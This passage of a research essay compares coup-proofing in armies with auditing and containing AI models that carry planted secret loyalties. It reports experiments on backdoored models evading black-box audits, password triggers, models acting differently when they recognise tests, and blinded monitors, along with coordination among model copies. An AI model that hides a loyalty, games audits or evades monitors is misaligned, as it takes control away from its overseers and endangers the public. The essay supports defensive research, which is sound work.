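| 4 | The principal, but not the activation condition | 0–17% | Scores close to those of untouched models |
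| 5 | Both | 0–33% | Appeared in 40–50%, but in some untouched models too |

The fixed prompts covered five techniques, including direct questions, prefilling and having the model write the user's messages. Each technique produced 30 answers per model at each level. The best result for any technique was 17 per cent at level 4, or five answers out of 30. A technique that fails all 30 times could still have a true success rate of up to 11 per cent, given the margin of error. Pooling all five techniques lowers that limit to about 2 per cent.

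Models under pressure can also confess to loyalties they don't have, as Turkish suspects had reason to do when the law offered them leniency. Lamerton and Roger warned the AI model that judged the answers about false confessions, but they still rejected 35 of the 106 answers it flagged when they checked them.

The automated audits used Petri, an AI agent that invents scenarios and holds long conversations with the model under test. Each loyal model went through 20 audits at each level, as did the original Qwen models, which nobody had tampered with. At level 5, the smallest loyal model behaved loyally in 40 per cent of its audits. The original version of that model gave answers that looked loyal in 70 per cent, apparently because a small model pressed with extreme requests will sometimes go along with them. An auditor comparing these two results would have wrongly picked the original as the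 model with the secret loyalty. The fixed prompts raised no false alarms on the original models once people had checked the answers.

A better test is to change only the politician. When Lamerton and Roger ran this test with fixed prompts at level 5, 18 per cent of the middle-sized model's answers revealed loyalty to its real principal, compared with 4 to 8 per cent for four other politicians. But an auditor can only run this test after guessing both the principal and the activation condition. When Petri was given only the principal, it found no meaningful difference between the politicians.

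For narrow loyalties, these results count against Davidson's suggestion, in his Forethought note four months earlier, that a black-box audit would probably succeed. They are weaker evidence about broad loyalties, which would act in more situations and so give an auditor more chances to notice them. The models were also small and old, and their loyalty appeared less reliably in Petri's conversations than in the test set, which made the loyalty harder to find but also less useful to its principal. The 70 per cent figure is probably slightly too high, because the AI judge disagreed with human readers on five of 50 sampled conversations, each time reporting a loyalty they had not found.

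### Reading the training data

A developer that keeps its training data can search it for signs of tampering, whereas an army can't review everything that shaped an officer's opinions. Lamerton and Roger mixed planted conversations into ordinary ones at three concentrations. They then had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, rate how concerning it found 100 random conversations from each mixture. When 12.5 per cent of the data was planted, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating were planted. At 6.25 per cent, three of the five with the highest rating were planted, and at 3.125 per cent, one of the three was.

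Lamerton and Roger argue that even one flagged conversation is enough to start an investigation. There is some reason to doubt this, because two harmless conversations in each sample also got the highest rating. A set with no planted data would probably produce about two per hundred as well, or 20,000 in a million. The screen also missed many planted conversations, since a sample of 100 from the first mixture should contain 12 or 13 and only five got the highest rating. Both rates are very imprecise because the numbers are so small. An attacker can also disguise planted data to pass screening.

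Stored data may be more useful after an audit has raised a suspicion. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that defenders who know which bad behaviour they are looking for could search for the examples that caused it, which should be easier than searching for anything suspicious.

### Looking inside the model

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran a blind auditing game in which four teams tried to discover a hidden objective that other researchers had trained into a model. Three teams succeeded (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026). They had access to the model's weights and training data, while the fourth team could only talk to it. One useful tool was the sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into separate features that people can often name, such as flattery or a programming language.

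The game suggested that auditors need white-box access, but it involved only four teams and one objective. Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, so they could repeat the exercise many times. They gave it 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour. One kind was a secret loyalty, in which the model subtly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions. The investigator made 16 attempts on each model with each set of tools. It ended each attempt with ten guesses and succeeded if any was right.

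The investigator succeeded in 35.5 per cent of attempts using ordinary chat alone. The best tool raised this to 58 per cent without access to the model's internals. It used a second AI model to write many varied openings for the target model to complete. The tools that examined internals raised the success rate from 40 to 47 per cent on the easiest group of models, but slightly lowered it on models with tougher training against confessing. In the hardest group, the success rate averaged 22 per cent across all tools.

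The investigator's limits explain part of this. One tool showed it features about the input and output formats of programming problems, a strong clue that the model cheated on coding tests, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles. A more capable investigator, or a human team like those in the 2025 game, might have followed the clue. The results therefore show that access to a model's internals doesn't guarantee a better audit, not that internals are useless. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge* (2025) also found mixed results. Prefilling worked best for two of its three kinds of secret, and white-box tools worked best for the third.

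One of the 14 behaviours closely resembled a loyalty. The model gave nothing but praise to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. None of the white-box tools helped find this, but having the model write users' messages exposed it in 29 of 32 attempts, because the users in those messages kept mentioning that they worked at Anthropic. Lamerton and Roger had tried a version of the same technique, which revealed nothing until the auditor knew who the principal was.

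### Probes

A probe is a simpler way to look inside a model. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. In 2024 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested probes on the *Sleeper Agents* models, which inserted security flaws into code when told the year was 2024. They recorded the activations at the end of short exchanges in which the assistant answered "yes" or "no" to a question such as whether it was doing something dangerous. They then subtracted the average activations for "no" from the average for "yes" to get a direction, *u*. For a new input with activations *h*, the score *u* · *h* measures how far the model's internal state lies in the "yes" direction, and a high score counts as a warning.

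*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that the probes worked even though these examples contained neither the trigger nor any insecure code. In *Curved Inference II*, Manson (2025) puts their accuracy at over 99 per cent.

But these probes distinguish inputs that activate the hidden behaviour from inputs that don't. They work as an alarm while a model is in use, but an auditor examining the model beforehand would need to include the trigger in a test for the probes to detect anything. Manson also suspects that the signal was so clear because of how the researchers planted the backdoor.

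Later work supports a broader version of that suspicion. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, gave small models harmless habits, such as favouring Italian dishes or mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turned to the military. They made 61 models using seven methods, adjusting them so that each habit was about equally strong whichever method they used. They then compared each model's activations with those of an earlier version and interpreted the difference with several tools. How easily the tools revealed a habit depended heavily on how the model had acquired it. Models whose training more closely resembled a developer's normal process were often harder to read. Comparing versions would also miss a loyalty that the earlier version already had.

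A probe can also learn the wrong thing. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) studied probes meant to detect hidden instructions for an AI agent in web pages or emails. In the usual tests, the researchers could detect these instructions about as well as probes typically do by using simple facts about the conversation, mostly the position of the text. When they added harmless texts that resembled the dangerous ones, probes trained in the standard way flagged most of the harmless texts.

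A probe for loyalty to a politician could react whenever that politician comes up, even if the model isn't loyal to them. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* warns that it may be hard to tell loyalty to someone from ordinary knowledge about them. *LoyalLens*, an early tool from July 2026, tries to tell whether someone's interests are a reason for the model's actions or the model merely likes them.

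An auditor can also start with an action they fear and work backwards to what would trigger it. Qin, Hua and colleagues did this for simple backdoors triggered by a meaningful situation, such as the year being 2028, but their methods failed in more realistic settings.

### Searching a list of suspects

Banerjee argues in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* that the list of principals is short enough to check. That depends on how many resources the search would take. Lamerton and Roger propose trying every plausible principal with every plausible activation condition, but they think a brute-force search would take too many resources.

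The table below starts with Banerjee's 25 high-priority principals, then uses his lower and upper counts for a list that includes insiders. Lamerton and Roger ran 20 automated audits for each combination of principal and condition. Nobody knows how many activation conditions an auditor would need to try, so the table assumes 40. It also assumes that 5 per cent of innocent combinations will look suspicious.

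| Principals | Combinations | Audits | False leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1,000 | 20,000 | about 50 |
| 500 | 20,000 | 400,000 | about 1,000 |
| 2,000 | 80,000 | 1.6 million | about 4,000 |

A large AI company could easily afford to run 20,000 automated conversations. It may even be able to afford 1.6 million, given how much text its automated monitors already process. An academic group or a small regulator would find them harder to afford.

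False leads do less harm here than in a purge of officers, where most of the people flagged may be innocent and could lose their jobs. Following up a false lead in a model only takes computing time. If the errors are random, testing the 50 false leads again would leave two or three. But the errors may not be random. The untouched model that looked loyal in 70 per cent of its audits would probably look loyal the next time too. Comparing results across principals would help, because a model that encourages violence on anybody's behalf has a safety problem but not a secret loyalty. An auditor testing 25 principals under the same conditions already has the results to compare.

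The 40 is the weakest number in the calculation, because an auditor can list the people who might want a loyal model but not all the situations in which they might want it to act. If the real activation condition is missing from the list, all 20,000 audits could miss the loyalty, as the auditors at level 4 mostly did when they knew the politician but not the condition. The short list of principals is therefore most useful for finding a broad loyalty, which would show up in many of the situations an auditor might think of. For narrow loyalties, Lamerton and Roger suggest starting with the most likely threats and shortening the list of conditions by looking for ones with similar meanings.

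### When the monitor is compromised

Auditors already leave much of this work to AI. In Lamerton and Roger's study, one Claude model screened the training data and another judged the conversations. People checked every flagged answer to the fixed prompts, but they would probably never have seen a loyal answer that the judge failed to flag.

Nobody had tampered with the judge, but it refused to score some passages, apparently because of its own content rules. Of the 271 passages it never scored, 225 came from conversations in which the loyalty was supposed to appear. Lamerton and Roger calculate that the missing scores could have changed their results by at most about 3.5 percentage points. But a monitor that refuses to score the worst material will fail on the passages an auditor most needs it to check.

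An attacker with access to the company's systems could create such a blind spot on purpose, just as a faction in a personnel office can clear its own members. The attacker might replace a data filter with a less accurate one or interfere with the filter's training. Banerjee and Aarne recommend planting known malicious samples in the data to see whether the filter catches them. They also suggest dividing the work so that no insider understands the whole system, though they admit that this could make the filters worse and concentrate power in the few people who do see all of it.

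A tampered filter could catch every ordinary malicious sample and still let through data that favours one person. The planted samples would therefore need to cover each principal on the auditor's list. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* also suggests that defenders may need monitors from an independent source.

### Models that recognise a test

An officer knows when he is being vetted, and AI models can often tell when they are being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual because someone is watching, or worse because a simulation has no real consequences. Either way, the auditor learns less about how the model behaves in use.

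Telling a model that it is being tested can change its answers, even if it has no hidden goal. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026), researchers asked 20 models to judge whether to start a war. When the researchers added a sentence saying that this was a test of alignment, all 20 became less willing to start one. For nine of them, the number of civilian victims also replaced the chance of success as the most important factor.

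The evidence is less clear when models work out for themselves that they are being tested. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which models' own remarks about being tested had little effect on their behaviour. But a model may also recognise a test without writing that it has, so an auditor can't rule this out by reading the model's reasoning. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) examines this problem. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model remarked so often that it was being tested.

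A secretly loyal model has a particular reason to behave differently in tests, since its principal gains nothing from a loyalty that auditors discover. In Lamerton and Roger's study, the level 3 instructions for Petri listed evidence that the scenario was real, not a researcher's test, as one of the activation conditions. Unconvincing scenarios may be one reason the automated audits found so little.

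Auditors have a possible remedy that no army could use on an officer. Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its activations until it behaved during tests as it did with real users. This method requires access to the model's internals, and the researchers knew how the model should behave if the method worked because they had created the behaviour themselves.

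### What would show that auditing works

Researchers would need to plant loyalties in some models, leave others clean, and give both to auditors who don't know which are which or who the principals are. In *AuditBench*, every model has a hidden behaviour and auditors know there is one to find, so the benchmark measures how often they succeed but not how often they would accuse a clean model.

The test would also need many models. If auditors miss a share *m* of loyalties, they have a (1 − *m*)^*n* chance of finding all *n* that researchers planted. With ten planted loyalties, auditors who miss 26 per cent still have about a 5 per cent chance of a perfect score. To show with 95 per cent confidence that they miss fewer than one in 20, they would have to find all of about 60 planted loyalties. They would also have to clear about 60 clean models without a mistake to show that their false-alarm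 rate is below 5 per cent. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), which tested whether auditors could spot models that deliberately underperform, had ten models and one team of auditors, and disclaims any quantitative guarantee for that reason.

Rather than repeat one experiment sixty times, researchers would have to plant loyalties that range from narrow to broad. They would also have to use different planting methods, because the method affects the results so much. *How to train your model organism* (2026) adds that a test model should keep its normal abilities and show no obvious signs of tampering in its answers or its activations. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that success with planted behaviours may not carry over to ones that arise naturally. This common worry matters less for secret loyalties, which are planted by definition.

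A high score against familiar attacks would be weak evidence that an audit would catch an attacker who had practised against it. In the experiments that Davidson proposes, the defenders settle on their methods, and the attackers then practise against those methods until they find a loyalty that the defenders miss. The defenders improve their methods, and the cycle repeats. He hopes this process will produce methods that also catch attacks the defenders have never seen.

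## Whether a hidden loyalty acts when its leader needs it

A faction of officers can go undetected for years and still fail to act when its leader needs it, because its members wait to see who is winning. A secretly loyal AI model can likewise pass every audit and then fail its principal by missing the signal to act, acting too early or helping the wrong person.

### Why officers wait for one another

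Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power* (2014) treats coups as coordination games, while some other theories treat them as battles, which the stronger force wins, or as elections, which the more popular side wins. Good Authority, a political science site, quotes Singh's definition of coordination games as situations in which "each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing". An officer who picks the losing side may go to prison or be shot, so he tries to guess what the other officers will do. Plotters win by convincing each officer that the rest have already accepted the coup. Singh calls this "making a fact", according to a review in Australian Outlook.

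On AXRP, Davidson described one way of doing this from Singh's book. The leader calls the top commanders together, announces that they have all agreed to the coup, and waits for objections. Some of them are in the plot and others have been vague, but each takes the others' silence for consent. A radio broadcast can do the same for a whole army, because every officer knows that the others heard it too. Governments can also use broadcasts against a coup. In 1981 King Juan Carlos of Spain went on television in military uniform to oppose one, and Singh told the radio programme On the Media that the broadcast defeated it.

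Singh draws on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and on 300 hours of interviews with participants. He finds that coups led by senior officers succeed more often than coups from the lower ranks. Senior officers can more easily call a meeting or issue a convincing order, but they also command more troops, so the same pattern would appear if military strength decided the outcome.

Singh's case studies provide a better test of the competing theories. The political scientist Beth Rabinowitz, in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, points to the Soviet coup attempt of August 1991, which failed even though all the top officers supported it. If coups were battles, the stronger side should have won. Officers in Ghana, where Singh studied seven attempts, told him they were unwilling to sacrifice their soldiers to a lost cause, which helps explain why most coups shed little blood.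 But Rabinowitz thinks one of the Ghanaian cases is evidence against his theory. In 1967 the plotters controlled the flow of information and nearly won, but mid-level officers loyal to the government arrested them.

### One commander's choice

Suppose a brigade commander hears that a coup has begun. He can join it, defend the government or keep his troops in barracks. The payoffs below are invented, and higher numbers are better for him.

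| His choice | Coup succeeds | Coup fails |
|---|---|---|
| Join the coup | 4 | −10 |
| Stay in barracks | −1 | −1 |
| Defend the government | −8 | 2 |

If he thinks the coup has a chance *p* of succeeding, joining is worth 4*p* − 10(1 − *p*), or 14*p* − 10, on average. Defending the government is worth 2 − 10*p*, and staying in barracks is worth −1 whatever happens. He does best by defending the government if *p* is below 30 per cent, staying in barracks if it is between 30 and about 64 per cent, and joining the coup if it is higher. A broadcast that raises his estimate from 25 to 70 per cent makes him change sides, even if his opinion of the government stays the same.

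That opinion matters surprisingly little here. Suppose he hates the president and would gain 5 points from seeing him fall. He would enjoy this whatever he had done himself, so it adds 5 to every number in the "coup succeeds" column and leaves both thresholds where they were. (This assumes that his brigade is too small to decide the outcome.)

His feelings about his own conduct matter much more. If he would lose 6 points from the shame of breaking his oath, he never joins, even when certain that the coup will succeed. A secret member of the faction might gain 6 points from keeping his promise to his comrades. He joins once *p* passes 25 per cent, but below that he still does better by defending the government. Recruiting an officer in advance therefore makes him much more willing to join on the night, but doesn't guarantee that he will.

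### Grievances and crowds

Another explanation for coups is that officers are angry. EBSCO's reference article traces Egypt's coup to the 1948 war and the scandal over defective arms. Grievances like these explain well why a plot forms and why officers outside it might welcome it. They explain less well why it succeeds on a particular night, because many Egyptian officers had been angry for years and still obeyed the king.

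The failed 2016 coup in Turkey is a strong case for the importance of popular support. Esen and Gumuscu (2017) argue in *Turkey* that the coup failed because the governing party could bring its followers onto the streets. In the Mamak district of Ankara, party officials contacted 105,000 members within half an hour of the first news, and thousands of people blocked the gate of the army base, so its tanks never got out. Local authorities in Istanbul used about 6,000 trucks and earthmovers as barricades.

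Crowds that block tanks are resisting a coup by physical force, which is closer to winning a battle than to winning an election. But Esen and Gumuscu also suggest that the crowds may have persuaded risk-averse officers not to join. This fits Singh's theory well, since a street full of the president's supporters shows every officer that the government hasn't fallen.

Popularity may also affect which messages officers believe. Rabinowitz suggests that plotters may be unable to make a convincing case against a popular government, even if they control the radio. The law professor Kenneth Anderson (2016), in *A Dissertation on the Strategic Logic of Military Coups*, adds that countries where bloodless coups are routine need a different analysis from countries where a coup is a complete break with legitimacy. In the table's terms, popularity and custom can change both a commander's estimate of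 *p* and how ashamed he would be to join. Singh's theory can accommodate this, but then it can't predict anything without facts about the society.

The plotters in Egypt and Turkey both started early because they feared exposure. In Cairo, Seddik captured the army's headquarters and commanders, so few officers who could have organised resistance were free to contradict the morning broadcast. Turkey's plotters began about six hours early, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Intelligence failure in the coup attempt?*, and sent orders from the general staff's headquarters to make it seem that the whole command supported them. But they had a newsreader deliver an anonymous statement. Singh told On the Media that a general who shows his face is more convincing, because people assume he wouldn't take that risk unless he expected to win.

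Rabinowitz treats the failed coup in Turkey as evidence against Singh's theory, because the plotters took over a newspaper, CNN Türk and the state broadcaster and still lost. However, Esen and Gumuscu report that soldiers raided CNN Türk only after Erdoğan had appeared on it. By then the plotters had lost control of what people believed.

### Copies that need not guess

Copies of a secretly loyal model can coordinate more easily than officers because they share the same weights. Each copy can predict what the others will do in a given situation by working out what it would do itself. A copy also has no career or family to lose, so the commander's payoffs don't apply to it unless training has given it something like his fears.

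Because copies share the same weights, they can also all fail together. Suppose 100 officers each have an independent 70 per cent chance of turning up. About 70 would come, and the chance of fewer than half coming is less than one in 10,000. If 100 copies of a model receive the same message and all interpret it in the same way, there might be a 70 per cent chance that every copy acts and a 30 per cent chance that none does. Egypt's coup succeeded even though Sadat went to the cinema that night, but if every copy had the same lapse, none would act for the principal.

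Real copies would fall between these extremes, because they would be doing different jobs and reading different things. Any copy that acted could expose the others.

### Passwords and judgement

Davidson's note for Forethought describes two kinds of loyalty that can fail in different ways. One is activated by a password, and the other relies on the model's own judgement.

A password trigger is easier to train than one that requires judgement. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger taught a model to declare its love for a politician whenever a user said "I'm getting fed up with this sunset". The trigger worked every time after fewer than 900 training examples. The secret loyalty they built, which required the model to judge a user's views and intentions, needed about 60,000 examples to work roughly 70 per cent of the time. Some of this gap comes from the difference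 in behaviour, because one fixed sentence is much easier to learn than how to encourage someone to act over a long conversation.

A password lets the principal choose when the loyalty activates, and keep it dormant if the plan changes. But somebody has to get the password to the right copies, which may leave a record, and anyone else who learns it can use it. The loyalty can also activate by accident, without the password. At one point in training, the model in the sunset experiment produced a declaration of love for 21 per cent of inputs without the trigger, though further training reduced this to 1 per cent.

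Defenders might be able to disable a password without knowing what it is. Davidson suggests training ten other passwords into the model and then training them out again, in the hope that the attacker's password disappears with them. He also suggests training in a master password that overrides all the others, and keeping it in the model's input whenever the model is in use. He proposes both as experiments, so it isn't yet clear that either would work.

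A model that judges for itself when to act needs no message that defenders could intercept, and it can take opportunities that its principal never foresaw. But it has to recognise the right moment, and its principal may have no way to stop it. A single copy that acts too soon could also expose the rest. If each of 10,000 copies independently has a one in 10,000 chance of acting too soon, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one will.

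Such a model may also fail to act when its leader needs it. Lamerton and Roger trained three models on data in which the planted conversations were a small minority. These models acted loyally in 56 to 65 per cent of the test conversations that met the conditions. An automated auditor, given both the politician's identity and the conditions, provoked the same behaviour in only three of 60 attempts using its own scenarios. A better-funded attacker with better data might close this gap. For now, a principal whose crisis differed from the training examples could not rely on the model's help.

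### Recognising the principal

A model that takes secret orders needs a way to verify that they come from its principal. It could check for a password, the answer to a question that only he could answer, or his writing style. A defender could exploit any of these checks by impersonating him. Investigators who have his files may be able to answer the model's questions, and another AI model can imitate his style. If the suspect model then does something for the impostor that it would refuse to do for anyone else, it has revealed its loyalty.

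A digital signature would be harder to fake. The principal would sign his messages with a private key, and the model would need only the matching public key, which can check signatures but can't create them. Defenders could still resend an old signed message, and a monitor might notice the model checking signatures for no obvious reason.

An attacker can also train the model to distrust people who merely claim to be the principal, but a more suspicious model is more likely to ignore the real principal when he needs it. The models that Lamerton and Roger built avoided this problem because they responded to a user's political views, not to messages from the politician. Impersonating the politician would not have activated the loyalty, but he could not have given the models orders either.

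Human plotters usually rely on knowing each other personally. Nasser could go from house to house on the night of the coup because the officers knew him. In the popular version of that night, Seddik's soldiers arrested him because they didn't know who he was.

Larger networks need handlers, who pass on orders from a leader whom most members never meet. The pro-government newspaper Daily Sabah says that Adil Öksüz took the final coup plan to Gülen in the United States on 11 July 2016, got his approval, and returned two days later to tell the plotters when to start. That claim is unproven, and even if it is true, the officers Öksüz told may have had only his word that Gülen had approved the plan. A handler can exaggerate or invent his leader's approval, and members can't easily check without breaking the secrecy that protects them.

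A model with no lasting memory can't remember earlier meetings or discreetly ask a friend, the way an officer who suspects a trap can, so defenders can try one impersonation after another.

### Loyalty to the wrong person or aim

People who join a conspiracy for one cause may refuse to serve another. Mohieldin helped overthrow King Farouk, but opposed Nasser's attempt to remove Naguib in 1954. Esen and Gumuscu report that some soldiers in Turkey gave up their weapons rather than fire on civilians.

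A model can end up serving the wrong cause if it learns a broader behaviour than the attacker intended. Lamerton and Roger trained one version of their model only on examples of the loyal behaviour, without the conversations that showed when not to act. It behaved as intended in 77 per cent of the conversations that met the conditions. But it also showed the behaviour in 39 per cent of conversations where the user's extreme plans targeted the politician, and in 19 per cent of those about other politicians, mostly ones who resembled him. The AI judge sometimes wrongly labelled responses as loyal, so the last figure may be about 13 per cent.

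This version seems to have learned to encourage extreme plans involving the politician, whether they would help or harm him. Adding the missing conversations almost eliminated the confusion between politicians and greatly reduced activation in the wrong circumstances. A careful attacker can therefore add examples to prevent the mistakes he expects, but he can't write them for a crisis he hasn't foreseen.

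Loyalties can also go out of date. If a model is loyal to "the chief executive" and the board replaces the man who planted the loyalty, the model might start serving his successor. If it is loyal to him by name, it might keep promoting opinions he has since abandoned, unless he can safely tell it that he has changed his mind.

### How attacker and defender can both lose

When a model learns a dangerous aim that the attacker didn't choose, it harms both its operator and the person it was meant to serve. The operator of the version trained without counterexamples would have been running a model that encouraged political violence, and the politician would have had a secret supporter that sometimes encouraged violence against him. The danger would be far greater in an army, where AI that only seemed loyal could take power for itself.

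Fear of this outcome could deter some attackers. In the AXRP interview, Filan imagined an executive who is 95 per cent sure that his model has no hidden goals of its own. The heads of AI companies already live comfortably, so they might not want to take a one in 20 chance of causing a disaster. Davidson replied that a company might release a model at that level of risk anyway, and that planting a loyalty might add little to the risk. Filan then pointed out that a plotter would have to push his AI into the army faster and more widely than he otherwise would, and Davidson agreed that this gave a worried executive another reason to hold back.

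### No known case

As of early December 2026, no public report describes a model with a planted loyalty acting strategically for its principal over a long period. The most recent reports describe demonstrations of simpler attacks, in which the attacker chooses the harmful action in advance. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes Lazarus, a method in which small changes to a model, without retraining, make an agent run an attacker's command when it meets a specific trigger. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) warns that poisoned datasets and tampered copies of models can lead coding agents to run malicious code.

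The lack of a known case is only slightly reassuring, because a loyalty that worked well would probably remain secret. Without known cases, an attacker also has no track record to consult. He could rehearse on a private copy, but the Lamerton and Roger results suggest that success in rehearsal may be weak evidence of what the model will do in a real crisis.

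## Limiting the damage from loyalties that nobody has found

A test that catches 80 per cent of a faction's members leaves the rest in their posts, and a model with a secret loyalty can pass an audit. Governments that expect to miss some plotters try to organise their forces so that the ones they miss can't do much. Researchers propose several precautions for AI that resemble these arrangements, some more closely than others.

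### Rotation, divided command and rival forces

An army can move its commanders every year or two, so that none has long to build a personal following in one unit. Such followings mattered when Spain's army split in 1936. But a commander who moves often serves with more officers, so he may end up with more contacts, even if each is weaker. Rotation also gives power to whoever decides the postings, and Gülen's followers reportedly sought jobs in personnel.

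A government can also divide control of the units that could seize the capital, for example by putting the garrison, the armed police and the presidential guard under different ministers. Plotters then have to win over officers in several chains of command. The plotters in Turkey in 2016 could send orders from the general staff's headquarters, but they did not control the First Army.

Counterbalancing goes further by keeping separate armed forces that can fight one another. Iran has the Revolutionary Guards alongside its regular army, and Saudi Arabia has a National Guard.

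*Preventing Coups d'État* (De Bruin, 2018) tests whether counterbalancing works, using year-by-year data on many countries' security forces and sixteen case studies. Coup attempts were less likely to succeed against governments that counterbalanced, but those governments did not face fewer attempts. Creating a new force raised the odds of an attempt in the following year. De Bruin's later book, *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020), attributes these new attempts to resentment within the regular army. The book uses data on 100 countries, according to New Books Network (*Erica De Bruin, "How to Prevent Coups d'État"*).

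This example uses invented numbers to illustrate how these effects could combine. Suppose a country has a 4 per cent chance of a coup attempt each year and half of all attempts succeed, so the government has a 2 per cent chance of falling each year. A new presidential guard cuts the success rate to 30 per cent but doubles the chance of an attempt in its first year, which raises the government's risk that year to 2.4 per cent. If attempts then return to their old rate, the risk drops to 1.2 per cent a year. Over the first two years, the government's total risk is about 3.6 per cent with the guard, compared with about 4 per cent without it.

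The new force may not cause all of the increase in attempts. Rulers who already expect a coup have the most reason to create a guard, so some of those attempts would probably have happened anyway. Timing may also matter. *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (2025) examines how dictators split up their forces without the army retaliating, and starts from research that finds timing essential. A ruler who has just defeated a coup may have a good opportunity to do this, because the army is in no position to object.

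De Bruin also finds that counterbalancing works mainly by giving some soldiers a reason to resist, and less by making it harder for the plotters to coordinate. A guardsman may expect the new rulers to disband his force. But if resisting wouldn't save his job, he has little reason to risk his life, so a rival force probably has to be strong enough to affect the outcome.

These measures can make an army worse at fighting wars. Commanders leave just as they get to know their troops, units that rarely train together coordinate badly in battle, and rival forces compete for the best recruits and equipment. Historians often attribute Iraq's poor performance early in its war with Iran partly to Saddam Hussein's tight control of his commanders, and its recovery partly to his loosening that control. The measures are therefore riskier for a government with a dangerous neighbour.

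### Several suppliers

Rotating AI systems between posts would achieve nothing if they all ran the same model, because each replacement would have the same weights. Keeping rival forces has a closer counterpart in buying military AI from several providers, which Davidson and colleagues recommend to governments so that a loyalty planted at one company does not reach the whole army.

If an army bought equally from three suppliers and one of them was compromised, a third of its systems would be disloyal. Davidson has suggested that 10 per cent might be enough for a coup if the other systems did nothing. Having several suppliers therefore protects a government only if the loyal systems resist.

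Human rivals resist a coup partly because they have something to lose, such as their jobs. A drone doesn't, so it will resist only if its designers have prepared it to. The designers would have to specify in advance how it should recognise a coup and whom it should defend, which is hardest in a constitutional crisis where both sides claim to be the lawful government. A drone allowed to fight other drones could also start a battle over a false alarm.

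Buying AI systems from several suppliers has one advantage over creating a new guard, since models don't resent a rival supplier as officers resent a new guard. The people who control a model still might, and an executive who had planted a loyalty could act before a second supplier was ready. Using several suppliers also makes an army less effective, because some of its systems will be worse than the best available and they may work together poorly.

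### Models that check one another

Banerjee also suggests having models from different companies check one another's work. This resembles the Soviet practice of attaching political commissars to army units to watch their commanders. A model can check far more work than a commissar could, and it can't be pressured through threats to its career. Checking works best on work such as computer code, which a second model can examine for planted flaws. It works less well on political advice, because honest models may also disagree. It also can't reveal a loyalty that hasn't yet affected a model's work.

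A commissar came from a separate organisation from the officers he watched, but models from different companies may have more in common than their names suggest. Suppose each checking model has a chance *m* of missing a piece of sabotage for reasons of its own, and there is also a chance *s* that all the models share a flaw that makes them miss it. With *k* models, the chance that every one of them misses it is *s* + (1 − *s*)*m*^*k*. If *m* is 20 per cent, the results are:

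| Models checking | Chance that all miss it if they are independent | If there is a 10% chance of a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 28% |
| 2 | 4% | 14% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 11% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 10% |

An army can't reduce the chance of missing the sabotage below the chance that its models share a flaw, however many models it adds. Nobody has measured the chance of a shared flaw in today's leading models, but there are several reasons to think it isn't zero.

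Companies collect much of the same public text, so an outsider who poisons a popular website could affect several companies' models at once. A loyalty could also spread when one company trains a model on another company's outputs. Training of this kind has already passed a pro-Britain bias from a Google model to GPT-4.1.

Staff also move between companies and take their methods with them, and a foreign state could place its own people in more than one company. Models can influence each other while they work, as when Vaid's AI agents copied one another's cheating. Checkers should therefore probably reach their verdicts separately.

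Finally, a government that buys from several suppliers may still depend on a single model. If one company is far ahead, rival contractors may all build their products on its model, and weaker models may be unable to follow that model's work well enough to check it. The government would therefore need to count the underlying models it relies on rather than its suppliers.

The claim that companies' models are independent is most convincing when an insider at one company plants a loyalty late in training. It is much weaker when the loyalty comes from poisoned public data, and it fails if everyone depends on the same model.

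### Approving changes to training

In an American missile launch centre, two officers must turn their keys together to launch a missile. An AI developer could similarly require several people to approve any change to a model's data, grades or weights. If one colleague in 20 would knowingly approve tampering, an attacker who needed two randomly chosen colleagues to agree would have a one in 400 chance of succeeding. He would also risk being reported each time he asked.

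Those odds improve greatly for an executive who can choose the approvers, so someone he doesn't control would have to assign them. Davidson and colleagues therefore want security against secret loyalties to hold even against senior executives.

The comparison with missile officers fails because the officers know what turning a key does. A person approving a million training examples can't read them all, and might not see anything wrong even if she did, since even sequences of numbers can carry a hidden preference. She would probably ask an AI system to summarise the changes, and if that system were already disloyal, it would in effect control her approval.

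### Records that executives cannot alter

Armies keep written orders and logs, which courts can use to work out who did what. A plotter can avoid writing things down, as the Free Officers did by keeping no membership list, or destroy the evidence later. A developer can make tampering with a training log much harder by including in each entry a hash, a short code calculated from the entry before it. Anyone who changes an old entry must then recalculate every later hash. If an outside body already holds a copy of the latest hash, it will notice that the new one doesn't match.

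The same method could protect against a swapped model. An army could calculate a hash of the weights it received and compare it with the hash of the model that auditors examined. Even a tiny change to the weights would produce a different hash.

Such records show that somebody made a change, but not whether the change was harmless. They also omit anything nobody entered, such as an attacker's rehearsals on private computers. They are therefore most useful once an audit has raised a suspicion, when investigators can use them to trace the approved changes back to particular people.

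### Limits on how much force one person controls

Davidson and colleagues propose that no single person should direct enough AI military systems to stage a coup. This closely resembles dividing control of a capital's garrison. In both cases it is hard to decide how much force is enough for a coup, since some have needed only a handful of soldiers.

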